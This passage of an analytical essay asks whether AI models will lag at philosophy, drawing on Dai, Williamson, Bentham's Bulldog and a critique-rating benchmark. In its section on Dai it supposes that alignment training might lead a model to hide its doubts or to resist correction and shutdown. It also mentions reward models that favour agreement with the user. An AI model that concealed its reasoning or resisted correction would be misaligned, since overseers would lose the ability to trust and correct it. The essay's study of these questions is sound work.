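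Reviewers at the main AI conferences reject most human papers too, so the agents failed a demanding test. A single round of reviews can show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing will take the repeat evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues are planning. Their claim that it is growing will look right if newer agents keep failing while success rates on verifiable tasks climb as steeply as in OpenAI's estimates.

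The result may not fully apply to philosophy. An agent writing a research paper has to run a long, messy project, and it can fail because of bad planning or a botched experiment. A philosophical argument can be a page long and needs no equipment. But mistakes in philosophy take longer to discover.

### Demand for judgement

Customer demand gives developers some reason to train for philosophical competence, or at least something close to it. Parekh thinks the market for AI help with non-coding work is far larger than the market for help with coding. The non-coding market includes a great deal of advice. People also ask for advice about their personal lives, where questions about fairness and what they owe each other often come up.

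A company that buys a coding agent can see whether the program runs, but someone who asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home may never find out whether the advice was good. When buyers can't judge quality, a developer may gain as much from making its model more agreeable as from making it wiser. Reward models tend to score answers higher when they agree with the user, and in that case this bias looks more like something the market would tolerate than a technical accident.

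AI companies are also recruiting philosophers. Steinbauer (2026), in the *Philosophy Now* column *News*, describes growing demand from technology companies for expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. Steinbauer cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put unemployment in 2024 at 5.1% among American philosophy graduates and 7% among computer science graduates. These figures are weak evidence about AI companies, because they cover all employers and the gap may be due more to a poor job market for programmers.

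Philosophers who draft rules for a model's behaviour have little direct effect on how well it reasons. They would have more effect by rating arguments for use in training. At ten minutes per argument, roughly the pace of Cooper and colleagues' raters, ten philosophers working full-time could rate about 120,000 arguments in a year, nearly twice the number of comparisons behind R1's preference score. Even at $200,000 each, their pay would total $2 million, about what three or four median OpenAI researchers use in coding agents over a year.

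So cost can't be the main obstacle for a large developer. If developers aren't buying ratings on this scale, they either expect too little benefit or doubt that the ratings would produce a good grader. That doubt has some basis, given how reward models and rubrics go wrong, but expecting too little benefit would be a matter of priorities, which a company could change quickly.

Philanthropists have so far paid mainly for philosophy about AI. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that Good Ventures, a charitable foundation, gave $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics. The group will study the largest challenges that advanced AI raises, and how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. A large grant from Longview Philanthropy supports a new initiative on artificial consciousness at the University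 of Toronto.

$5.3 million is a lot of money for academic philosophy. At list prices, it would cover a year of coding-agent use by about nine median OpenAI researchers, or about 230 days of use by one heavy user. A philosopher's salary pays for human thought rather than AI use. That thought might later help to train or test AI systems, but neither initiative exists to make AI systems better at philosophy.

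### Rules that call for judgement

Developers' own rules for their models may create more demand for philosophical competence than outside funding does. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

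According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. OpenAI therefore wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, such as the chance that a user will regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

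Doing this well takes an everyday form of philosophical competence. The model has to notice which considerations the user has missed and explain them fairly. To train for this, a developer needs examples in which the right response is hard to see, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy because several reasons all support the same answer. A model could get them right without learning how to handle a real conflict between the five values.

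### Philosophy as a bottleneck

Even if developers neglect philosophy now, an optimist could expect this to change. As AI speeds up the rest of research, the parts it does badly take up a larger share of the time, so improving them becomes more valuable.

Suppose philosophical judgement makes up 5% of the work in some project, and AI does the other 95% k times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

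1 / (0.05 + 0.95/k).

If the other work runs 10 times faster, the whole project runs about 6.9 times faster, and judgement takes up 34% of the remaining time. If the other work runs 100 times faster, the project runs about 16.8 times faster, and judgement takes up 84%. At that point, doubling the speed of the other work would make the project only 9% faster, while doubling the speed of judgement would make it 72% faster. Any company paying for the project would have good reason to invest in judgement.

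The calculation assumes that nobody can skip the slow part. This is roughly true in a medical case that Kapoor and colleagues discuss. AI may speed up drug discovery, but regulators require clinical trials, which still take years. Philosophers can't impose a similar requirement. A company can release a chatbot without a defensible view on whether chatbots are conscious, because the software will work without one and customers won't insist on it.

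Developers move effort towards problems they can't ignore. EconoTimes reports that work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, more than in any other research area the company tracks. OpenAI linked the rise partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But a mistake in ethics or decision theory may never cause an incident that anyone recognises as one.

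The bottleneck argument is therefore most convincing for judgement that AI companies need in their own research. They will want models that can design a useful evaluation or choose a promising research direction, because poor choices waste computing power. They have much less reason to want a model that reasons well about the moral status of animals. Even where the argument works, companies invest after the bottleneck appears, so the models' judgement will lag for a time.

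Strohmaier expects investment for a different reason, which is that money will soon buy more philosophy than it did in the past, when it mostly bought time to think. Strohmaier predicts that philosophy will become "capital-intensive", with AI systems driving a significant portion of the research and those who spend more on running them getting better results.

Strohmaier's argument rests on how much one area of philosophy depends on others. An answer to a question in metaphysics may depend on claims about language, knowledge or physics, and no person can follow every connection. AI agents could search distant debates for relevant claims, formalize published theories and look for counterexamples on a large scale. There is always another counterexample to try, so extra computing power always has a use. Strohmaier assumes no technology beyond what the leading developers already have.

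Strohmaier concedes that this works best in areas with some means of verification, such as decision theory. Elsewhere, Strohmaier expects AI systems to help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium" by exploring thousands of possible moves in a debate and different ways of combining philosophers' judgements. But more computing power extends the search without necessarily improving judgement of the results. If a system generates ten thousand objections to a theory of consciousness, someone still has to recognise the few that matter.

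A foundation could also pay to run existing models on philosophical problems for months, and the developer would earn money without having to train the models further. This might produce good philosophy without narrowing the gap in competence. An impressive result could then persuade developers to train for more such results, much as success in mathematics made mathematics a showcase.

### Training against doubt

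In December 2025 Dai argued that alignment training may work directly against philosophical competence. Developers use this training to make a model serve human wishes or keep to values they have chosen.

Dai starts from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Philosophers have not settled these questions, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about them. Some of the views still in contention imply that serving human wishes could be wrong. If there are objective moral truths, an AI system should perhaps follow them when they conflict with what people want, and conflicts are likely because people are often bad at moral philosophy. If an agent's real values are instead the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, an AI system's values might differ from any human's. A system that takes these views seriously can't be certain that it ought to do what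 people want, so training for loyalty will tend to penalise the reasoning that leads to this doubt.

Suppose a model writes eight answers on whether it should let its developer shut it down, and all eight conclude that it should. Six say so plainly, and the grader gives them 8 out of 10. The other two first consider at length whether obedience might be wrong, and the grader gives them 6. The plain answers have an advantage of about +0.58 and the doubtful ones about −1.73, so the update discourages the doubt even though the doubtful answers reached the conclusion the developer wanted. If the grader had scored only the conclusion, all eight would have had the same score and the model would have learned nothing from them.

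Dai thought a model might respond to such training by adopting a firm view that there are no objective moral truths, since that view fits most easily with loyalty. It might instead profess uncertainty about metaethics but never apply it to its own values, which would distort its reasoning about AI values in general. Or it might hide its doubts, which would also be a safety problem. Dai had only recently come to the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it. It also assumes that a model's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does.

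Perhaps the best reply is that reliable conduct doesn't require certainty. A judge can wonder whether morality is objective and still apply the law, and a civil servant can argue against a policy and then carry it out. Moral uncertainty may even give an AI system a reason to accept human oversight, since people could correct it if its values are wrong.

OpenAI's current rules allow such a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Spec includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Mowshowitz adds that the model should report disagreements with decisions while supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. A grader who followed these rules would have no reason to mark down the two doubtful answers. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which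 puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Dai's argument may apply more strongly to a model that learns to hold values as its own than to one that learns whose instructions come first.

The reply is weaker for future systems than for present ones. A civil servant defers to the government partly because it may know better. Dai points out that a system far more competent than its overseers would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters, and would find this hard to justify.

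Someone who responded to Dai suggested dividing the work among a system that does philosophical research with no sense of itself as an agent, other systems that plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools that follow instructions. This would protect the research system only if its developer left out the usual training for loyalty. The planning systems would also need to be competent enough to recognise good philosophy.

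The evidence is indirect. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for long answers made a small model overconfident, which shows that training a model out of one behavior can make another worse. METR's result cannot settle the question because it compares models with people, and Dai's argument is about what alignment training does to one model.

Researchers could test this directly by having the same model judge pairs of structurally identical arguments before and after alignment training. One argument in each pair would be about whether an AI system should obey its developer, and the other about whether a soldier should obey an officer. If Dai is right, training should make the model worse mainly at judging the arguments about AI. If it gets equally worse at both, the training has probably just made it more cautious about challenging authority. Researchers could also ask the model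 about moral realism at each stage. A sharp move towards denying objective moral truths, with no better arguments to support it, would support Dai's view.

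## Whether philosophy needs different methods from science

Even a developer that badly wants to improve its models' philosophy has to know how, and Dai suspects that nobody does. In June 2023 Dai wrote that people seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods they use in the two fields don't look very similar. Dai thought it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

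If philosophers and scientists use different methods, automating science would not necessarily automate philosophy. That would remove one reason to expect philosophy to keep up without special effort, but it wouldn't show that philosophy will lag. People do both with the same brain, and the same basic training has taught language models tasks as different as translating French and writing computer programs.

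### Formal models of good reasoning

Dai's main evidence is that people have partial formal models of good reasoning in mathematics and in science, but nothing comparable for philosophy. In mathematics the model is axiomatic set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics using the rules of logic. The axioms and rules define a correct proof so exactly that a program can check one. (Lean uses a different foundation that does the same job.)

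For science, Dai points to Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It represents all observations so far as a string of zeros and ones, and treats every computer program that prints such a string as a hypothesis. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. When a new digit arrives, the method discards the programs that predicted it incorrectly. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict a 1.

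Suppose the digits so far are 0101010101, and consider just two programs that fit them. One prints "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints "01" five times and then 1s forever, and is 15 bits long because it is more complicated. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−15, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, it rules out the first program, and the second gets all the weight.

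If every program is included and a program of L bits generates the digits, the method will assign the correct next digit a probability below one half on fewer than L occasions, however long the string gets. Each such failure removes more than half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, under a standard rule about how programs are written, so less than 2^−L would remain after L failures. But the true program alone still has a weight of 2^−L, so L failures are impossible.

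Dai accepts that these models are far from perfect. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet will ever print anything. The length of a program also depends on the choice of programming language, which is arbitrary and can matter a lot when there is little evidence.

It is hard to see how to apply Solomonoff induction to a question such as whether utilitarianism is true, because the method needs observations that would come out differently if utilitarianism were false, and nobody knows what those would be. A researcher could give it philosophers' judgements about moral cases instead, but it would then learn to predict what philosophers think, including their mistakes. It also cannot explain why anyone should favour short programs, which is a question in the philosophy of science that people have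 to answer by other means.

According to Dai, a better understanding of mathematics and science has let people formalise them, make faster progress in them, and make AI systems better at them. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* drew a reply asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well.

The history does not fit this account perfectly, because people and machines can apparently become good at a subject before anyone has a theory of how to do it. Greek mathematicians wrote excellent proofs more than two thousand years before anyone had axioms for set theory, physicists have never needed Solomonoff induction, and DeepSeek's researchers did not give R1-Zero a theory of mathematical reasoning. A formal model of proof does, however, help a great deal with building a checker such as Lean.

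### Williamson's case that philosophy is a science

Timothy Williamson, an emeritus professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In the lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?*, he distinguishes a narrow sense of "science", meaning natural science with its experiments and measuring instruments, from a broad sense, meaning any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence.

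Williamson complains that people slide from one sense to the other. They notice that philosophers don't do experiments and conclude that philosophy isn't a serious inquiry. The same reasoning would rule out mathematics, perhaps the most rigorous subject there is, and history. Williamson recalls an opponent who accepted this about history. When Williamson said that anyone who wanted to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg should ask a historian, not a physicist, the opponent denied that history was a source of knowledge at all.

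Mathematicians have proofs and philosophers mostly don't, but Williamson argues in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) that proofs have to start somewhere, and mathematicians cannot prove their first principles. When Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, he found that the principles he needed were not self-evident. He concluded in 1907 that people believe such principles because they can see that the consequences are true. Philosophers now call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A physicist can argue for a fundamental theory by showing that a few simple principles explain many separate facts, and a philosopher can argue for a theory of possibility or existence in the same way.

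Mathematics is also less complete than it looks to outsiders. In *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology* (2019), Williamson gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it if those axioms are consistent. To settle it, mathematicians would need a new axiom, which they would have to defend by something other than proof.

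Another apparent difference is that philosophers rely on intuitions about imaginary cases. Williamson describes someone who sets a watch at three o'clock by a clock that happens to have stopped at three. Most people judge that this person doesn't know it is three o'clock. They make the same judgement whether they watch this happen or only imagine it, and Williamson has tested this by tricking lecture audiences into real cases like this. He thinks people judge such cases with the same ability they use to judge everyday claims about what someone knows, or about what would happen if they acted differently, and not with a special philosophical faculty.

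In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018), Williamson argues that philosophers make progress by building simplified models, as biologists do, but fail to notice because they are looking for laws without exceptions. Biologists rarely discover such laws, because animals are too complicated. Instead, they build models such as a pair of equations that describes how numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall. The equations ignore nearly everything about real foxes, but they help to explain why the two populations oscillate out of step.

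One of his examples is a lottery with 100,000 numbered tickets and one winner drawn at random. Suppose someone decides to accept any statement that is at least 95% likely. They accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and also that it is at most 95,000, since each has a probability of 95%. But the probability that both are true is only 90%, so they can't accept the two statements together. Any threshold between 0% and 100% leads to the same problem if there are enough tickets. The model is unrealistic, since real buyers don't know how many tickets have been sold, but it quickly exposes a problem with the natural idea that we should believe whatever is probable enough.

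Williamson also points out that philosophy overlaps with fields that everyone agrees are making progress. Linguists who study meaning took some of their basic models from philosophers, and the two groups often work on the same questions. If linguists are making progress on those questions, it would be odd to say that philosophers are making none.

These arguments make a sharp division between philosophy and science hard to defend, but they give only limited support to optimism about AI. Williamson compares philosophy with choosing axioms and designing simplified models. AI's most impressive results in mathematics have been proofs from axioms that mathematicians already accept. A system could be superhuman at such proofs and still be a poor judge of whether a new axiom is worth adopting, or of which simplifications in a model are harmless. Williamson thinks most philosophers also have to learn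 how to judge simplifications.

### Whether the label matters

A reader of Nardo's 2025 note replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in its list of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all of them read just as well. The reader concluded that Williamson was arguing about a word. On this view, the feedback each field receives is what matters for AI. An AI system that decided 2 + 2 = 5 or that quantum mechanics was false would soon run into trouble, but only people could stop one that decided it had a moral duty to spread spiralism, a quasi-religious set of ideas that has circulated among chatbots and some of their users.

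Nardo replied that the note had listed Williamson's conclusions and left out the arguments. The reply is fair, since the arguments about axioms and models concern what philosophers do and would be hard to adapt to religion. But they don't answer the point about feedback, because two people can both use inference to the best explanation and differ greatly in how soon they find out they are wrong.

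Williamson thinks philosophers have evidence, because he counts everything a person knows as that person's evidence. In philosophy this includes logical proofs, common sense, the findings of other sciences, and judgements about real and imaginary cases. Conflict with any of it counts against a theory. The judgements about cases are the weak point because, as Williamson concedes in *Degrees of Freedom* (2021), philosophers currently lack adequate methods for detecting errors in them. If everyone shares a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes misleads, asking more people won't reveal the mistake. He also accuses philosophers of making their theories more and more flexible to fit data they haven't examined critically, which natural scientists would recognise as overfitting.

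Finding counterexamples is the philosophical work that developers could most easily reward, but a model trained to find counterexamples that people accept would learn people's shared mistakes along with their insights. Williamson calls the habit of dropping a theory after one counterexample "error-fragile", because a single mistaken judgement can eliminate a true theory for good. He prefers to replace a theory only with a better one that also reproduces the old theory's successes. This policy is sounder but much harder to turn into an automatic reward.

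Newcomb's problem shows how far philosophers can disagree about what counts as feedback. One commenter on Nardo's longer post was amazed that someone could admit that people who take one box leave richer and still recommend taking both. The commenter thought the money settled the matter. Another replied that this outcome is practically part of the problem's description, so people who favour two boxes have known about it all along. Some of them think that a perfectly predictable choice isn't free, and they give advice only for free choices, so even a million repetitions of the experiment would not change their minds.

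Parts of other fields also lack feedback. A historian who misreads a politician's motives may never find a document that reveals the mistake, and a biologist who models an imaginary species with three sexes can't check the model against a real one. If AI lags in philosophy because feedback is missing, it should also lag in parts of history and theoretical biology. Williamson could then be right that philosophy is unexceptional, even if AI is much worse at it than at proving theorems.

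### Philosophy as whatever is left over

In the discussion of Nardo's note, Michael Dickens proposed that philosophy is roughly the problems left over after people move every problem they can study formally, by known methods, into a field of its own. Logic used to be philosophy, and so, more recently, were the questions that neuroscientists now study. Dickens concluded that this makes philosophy exceptionally difficult almost by definition.

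*Philosophy begins in wonder. -- Aristotle* (2008), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, disputes the remark in its title and similarly holds that philosophy begins when a community meets a problem that its current methods cannot handle. In ancient Greece, for instance, skilled speakers could argue persuasively for either side of a court case, and Plato took up the problem of what to do about it. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions when they have no other established method for answering them. Dai later agreed with most of Dickens's definition but thought "formally" was too strong a requirement. For Dai, a problem stops being philosophical once people have a usable method that they can state explicitly.

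If philosophy consists of the questions nobody has a method for answering, AI can never finish it. Each time a system found a way to settle a philosophical question, the question would leave the field, and critics could still say that AI had made no progress in philosophy. But the gap is measured relative to human experts, who face the same unsolved problems. The definition implies that these problems are hard for everyone, not that they are harder for AI than for people, and an AI system might be better than people at inventing the missing methods. AI Impacts defines philosophy as the study of confusing questions and still argues that human-level and superhuman AI systems would be philosophical.

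The simplest way to keep the answer from depending on how philosophy is defined is to fix the list of questions in advance. If someone wrote down a hundred philosophical questions in 2026 and an AI system found a convincing method for ten of them by 2030, those ten should count as successes in philosophy, whichever university department later adopted them.

The definition suggests a real cause of a lag, because without a method for finding answers there is usually no automatic check to train on. But a field can have a way to check answers without a method for finding them. Mathematicians, for example, often know how to check a proof that nobody yet knows how to find. Philosophy lacks an agreed way to recognise a right answer, which is a more specific problem than not knowing how to find one.

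### Philosophy as clarifying language

Dai and Williamson both seem to expect philosophers to produce general theories. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers should instead clarify language and dissolve the confusions it causes. On this view, someone who asks whether a decision is free if the brain caused it may not need a theory of free will once they see that "free" can mean "without a cause" or "without being forced", and that their worry comes from mixing up the two.

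Another participant in the discussion pointed out that language models may already be close to the best humans at this kind of philosophy. Millions of people use them to clarify and criticise writing, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving them at this. Progress would then consist of many people becoming less confused, without producing any grand solutions.

Similar views have respectable support. The British Academy describes academic philosophy as the patient investigation of the concepts that underlie thought, and *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson* (Kemp 2023) links Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine to the idea that philosophy should chiefly clarify and make things precise. Williamson rejects this idea. He thinks a philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". The comparison is less convincing for something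 as abstract as the relation of part to whole, which is harder to separate from people's concept of it.

Williamson argues better in Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson* that clarifying a concept involves assumptions that may be false. A philosopher may tell someone that their words must mean either A or B when there is a third possibility. In the example above, "free" might also mean "able to have done otherwise", and someone who meant that would still have a problem after the other two meanings were separated. Likewise, diagnosing a confusion means accusing someone of a particular error, and the accusation can be wrong.

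Claude Opus 4 made this kind of mistake when it blamed the wrong premise in the argument about Aunt Dahlia. So clarification requires the same judgement as other philosophy. Feedback on it can also be misleading, because a person who feels that a chatbot has cleared up a confusion may only have adopted the chatbot's assumptions, and will probably rate the conversation highly either way.

### What each view predicts for AI

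Nardo draws an optimistic prediction from Williamson's view. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, an AI system that can use the methods of the natural and formal sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through rare visionaries, developers could run many copies of a model on different parts of a problem. The second inference is weaker because copies of one model will tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies agreeing about an imaginary case may be little better evidence than one copy's judgment.

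Williamson's view also allows a more moderate prediction, which fits his own comparisons better. AI systems would be about as good at philosophy as they are at choosing axioms, judging a biologist's simplifications or interpreting an archive. They could be much worse at all of these than at proving theorems, and philosophy would catch up when the others did.

If Dai is right, philosophy will lag behind even these neighbouring fields until someone understands much better what philosophers do when they reason well. Dai thinks people have some general way of making slow progress on very confusing problems, though nobody can yet describe it, and accepts that there may be no method that works for every problem. A model might learn the human method from examples, but nobody could be confident that it had, because nobody could say what it was supposed to learn.

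Those who stress feedback expect AI progress to vary more by task than by subject. They expect models to improve quickly at spotting invalid arguments, but slowly at judging a historian's account of someone's motives or a theory of what people owe to future generations.

Researchers could test these predictions by comparing models with experts in philosophy, history and theoretical biology on questions that call for judgement and cannot be checked quickly. If the models matched the historians and biologists but fell clearly short of the philosophers, that would support Dai's view. If they fell short of all three by similar amounts, lack of feedback would be the more likely explanation.

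The Wittgensteinian prediction needs a different test because it is about the people who use AI. Researchers could ask people to discuss a philosophical puzzle with either a language model or a trained philosopher, and a week later give them a new puzzle that rests on the same confusion. If those who had talked to the model recognised the confusion as often as those who had talked to a philosopher, and didn't see it in puzzles where it was absent, there might be no gap left in this part of philosophy.

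## Whether general reasoning ability carries over to philosophy

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that Forethought published in 2026, bases much of its optimism about AI on the fact that people do both science and philosophy with brains that evolved for neither. The essay calls it a live possibility that philosophical competence will arrive by default with superintelligence, but doesn't predict it.

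### The evolution analogy

People seem to know many things that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. The essay adds some philosophical examples. Philosophers now plausibly know, for instance, that logical positivism is false. (This was the doctrine that a statement means something only if it is true by definition or if observation could confirm it.)

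Evolution selected for reproduction, not for getting philosophical questions right. This produced clever animals with a stock of intuitions, and philosophical ability was a by-product. Developers will probably aim at something closer to philosophical competence than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that AI systems should eventually surpass people at philosophy.

This is a good argument that competence is possible, since whatever lets people do philosophy can plausibly be copied, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Ruling out the leprechaun takes a preference for simple explanations, which any system that is good at science will also need. The argument is weaker for contested questions. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory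 of the first waking. The problem is how likely she should think it is, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog says one third, but other philosophers say one half. If experts can't agree on whether anyone knows the answer, the case is poor evidence that evolution gave people a reliable way to find it.

Evolution may also have selected for abilities closer to philosophy than the essay suggests. Early humans lived in groups where they had to justify their conduct, see through bad excuses and agree on who owed what to whom. A language model's practice at proofs and programs seems further from ethics, but the model starts from a vast amount of human writing, including most published philosophy, and evolution had nothing comparable to start from.

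Even someone who accepts the analogy could expect a long delay. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a philosophical argument, and engineering has since advanced much further than ethics.

The essay's other general argument is that philosophy is mostly *a priori*, meaning it can be done by thought alone. Studying Newcomb's problem doesn't require experiments, for example, so once AI systems can do philosophy, they could make progress faster than in fields where they have to wait for experimental results. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this argument concerns the speed of progress and doesn't show that AI will be any good at philosophy. The lack of experiments also removes a common way of catching mistakes.

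Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether some philosophical knowledge requires consciousness. For example, a system that has never felt pain might not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AI systems to do the moral reflection. The first answer works for judgements people already make, but it is harder to see how borrowed intuitions would help a system correct them. The second requires developers to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the philosophical questions they would want help with.

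### Consistent mistakes

The main reason the essay itself gives for doubting that AI will become competent at philosophy by default is that reasoning may only make beliefs consistent. A system that starts from mistaken intuitions could reflect carefully, remove every contradiction and still be wrong.

Suppose a system believes that only beings capable of speech matter morally, and also that newborn babies matter. When it notices the conflict, it could drop the rule about speech, which might lead it to care about animals, or keep the rule and stop caring about babies. Both resulting sets of beliefs are consistent, so logic alone doesn't favour either. In physics, someone can often settle a conflict between beliefs by making a measurement.

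Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence may need good starting intuitions and good habits of judgement to be accurate across every field where people can test it, and that these could carry over to fields where nobody can. A superintelligence might also avoid some human errors, such as neglecting the scale of large problems, which people do partly because they can't picture large numbers. Anyone who thinks reasoning only produces consistency also has to explain how people know that the universe is more than five minutes old, since the rival belief is also consistent.

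The reply is more persuasive for some parts of philosophy than for others. A system with a bad sense of when to prefer a simple theory will make bad predictions, and training will tend to correct it. But a system can believe that animal suffering is unimportant and still do excellent physics. If competence carries over from science, it probably carries over more fully to the theory of knowledge than to ethics. Bentham's Bulldog is undecided about whether a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at philosophy.

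### A test based on rating arguments

Cooper and colleagues provide the main direct evidence on whether philosophical ability rises with general ability. They compiled 442 short texts that each argue for a position, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety, along with 951 critiques. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each critique between 0 and 1 on seven dimensions, and models are scored on how closely their ratings match the experts'.

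*Centrality* is how much it would damage the position if the claims the critique attacks were false. *Strength* is how fully the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes about a quarter of it. The raters also score *correctness* (how much of the critique is true), *clarity*, *dead weight* (how much of it is irrelevant) and *single issue* (whether it sticks to one point), and give an *overall* rating.

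An example in the rubric shows why centrality and strength need separate scores. The position is that an AI system able to remember everything is potentially dangerous. A critic replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent with an excellent memory. The counterexample may well succeed, so the critique's strength could be high, but its centrality is very low because the position was never that memory always leads to danger.

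The dataset includes another critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, which correctly identifies the faulty premise. Three raters gave it between 0.95 and 1 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a high score, which Cooper and colleagues call a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of these mistakes.

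Cooper and colleagues compare models using a weighted ranking error. For every pair of critiques of the same position, they check whether the model ranks the two in the same order as the human rater. If it does, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between the two human scores, and if it ties them, the error is half that difference. They average the errors over the pairs for each position and then over all positions.

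If the human scores for three critiques are 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the pairwise differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. A model that swaps only the top two has an error of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A model that reverses the whole order has an error of 2.0/3, or about 0.67, and random guessing averages half of that. Because of the weighting, misordering two critiques that the human rater thought nearly equal adds little to the error.

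OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080. Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, the older GPT-4o had 0.146, and random ratings had 0.173. Random ratings get half the pairs wrong on average, so their error is half the average difference within a pair, which must therefore be about 0.35. This means GPT-5 got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by the size of the difference, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% margins of error are mostly around 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

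Within each company, newer models generally did better than older ones, and larger models better than smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had thought that safety training, or training to please users, might prevent this. Developers probably weren't training these models to rate philosophical critiques, so the improvement is good evidence that some ability carries over. The results don't show which part of the models' development caused the improvement.

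### What longer reasoning adds

Many models can reason at length before they answer, a mode that developers call "thinking". Cooper and colleagues compared the errors of ten pairs of models with and without it.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
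| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Six pairs improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. The average improvement was negligible, at about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

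Yet reasoning models lead the ranking. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3, a reasoning model, two days apart in April 2025, and o3 had an error of 0.094, against 0.127 for GPT-4.1. Their smaller versions, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, had errors of 0.104 and 0.128. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024 without extended reasoning, also beat OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1. So training for long reasoning is not the only way to get a good score, but the ranking doesn't suggest that it is useless.

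The two findings are compatible. In six of the ten pairs, the only change was a setting that lets the model reason for longer. The model's weights stayed the same, so if training on mathematics had improved its judgement of arguments, both scores would include the benefit. These six pairs measure the effect of extra reasoning while answering, and provide little evidence about the effect of training.

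The other four pairs, from Qwen and Mistral, compare separately trained models, so they come closer to testing the effect of training. The reasoning versions did better by 0.003 on average, well within the margin of error. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the two versions' training differed, and the ordinary versions may also have been trained on plenty of mathematics.

The models in the left-hand column also did some reasoning. Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs of analysis before it gave the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique a score of 0.9. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 without any written reasoning. Its error was 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned in writing first. The test was small, and the researchers averaged eight answers in one condition and three in the other. Still, the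 result suggests that reasoning helps models judge philosophical arguments, and that most of the benefit may come from the first few paragraphs.

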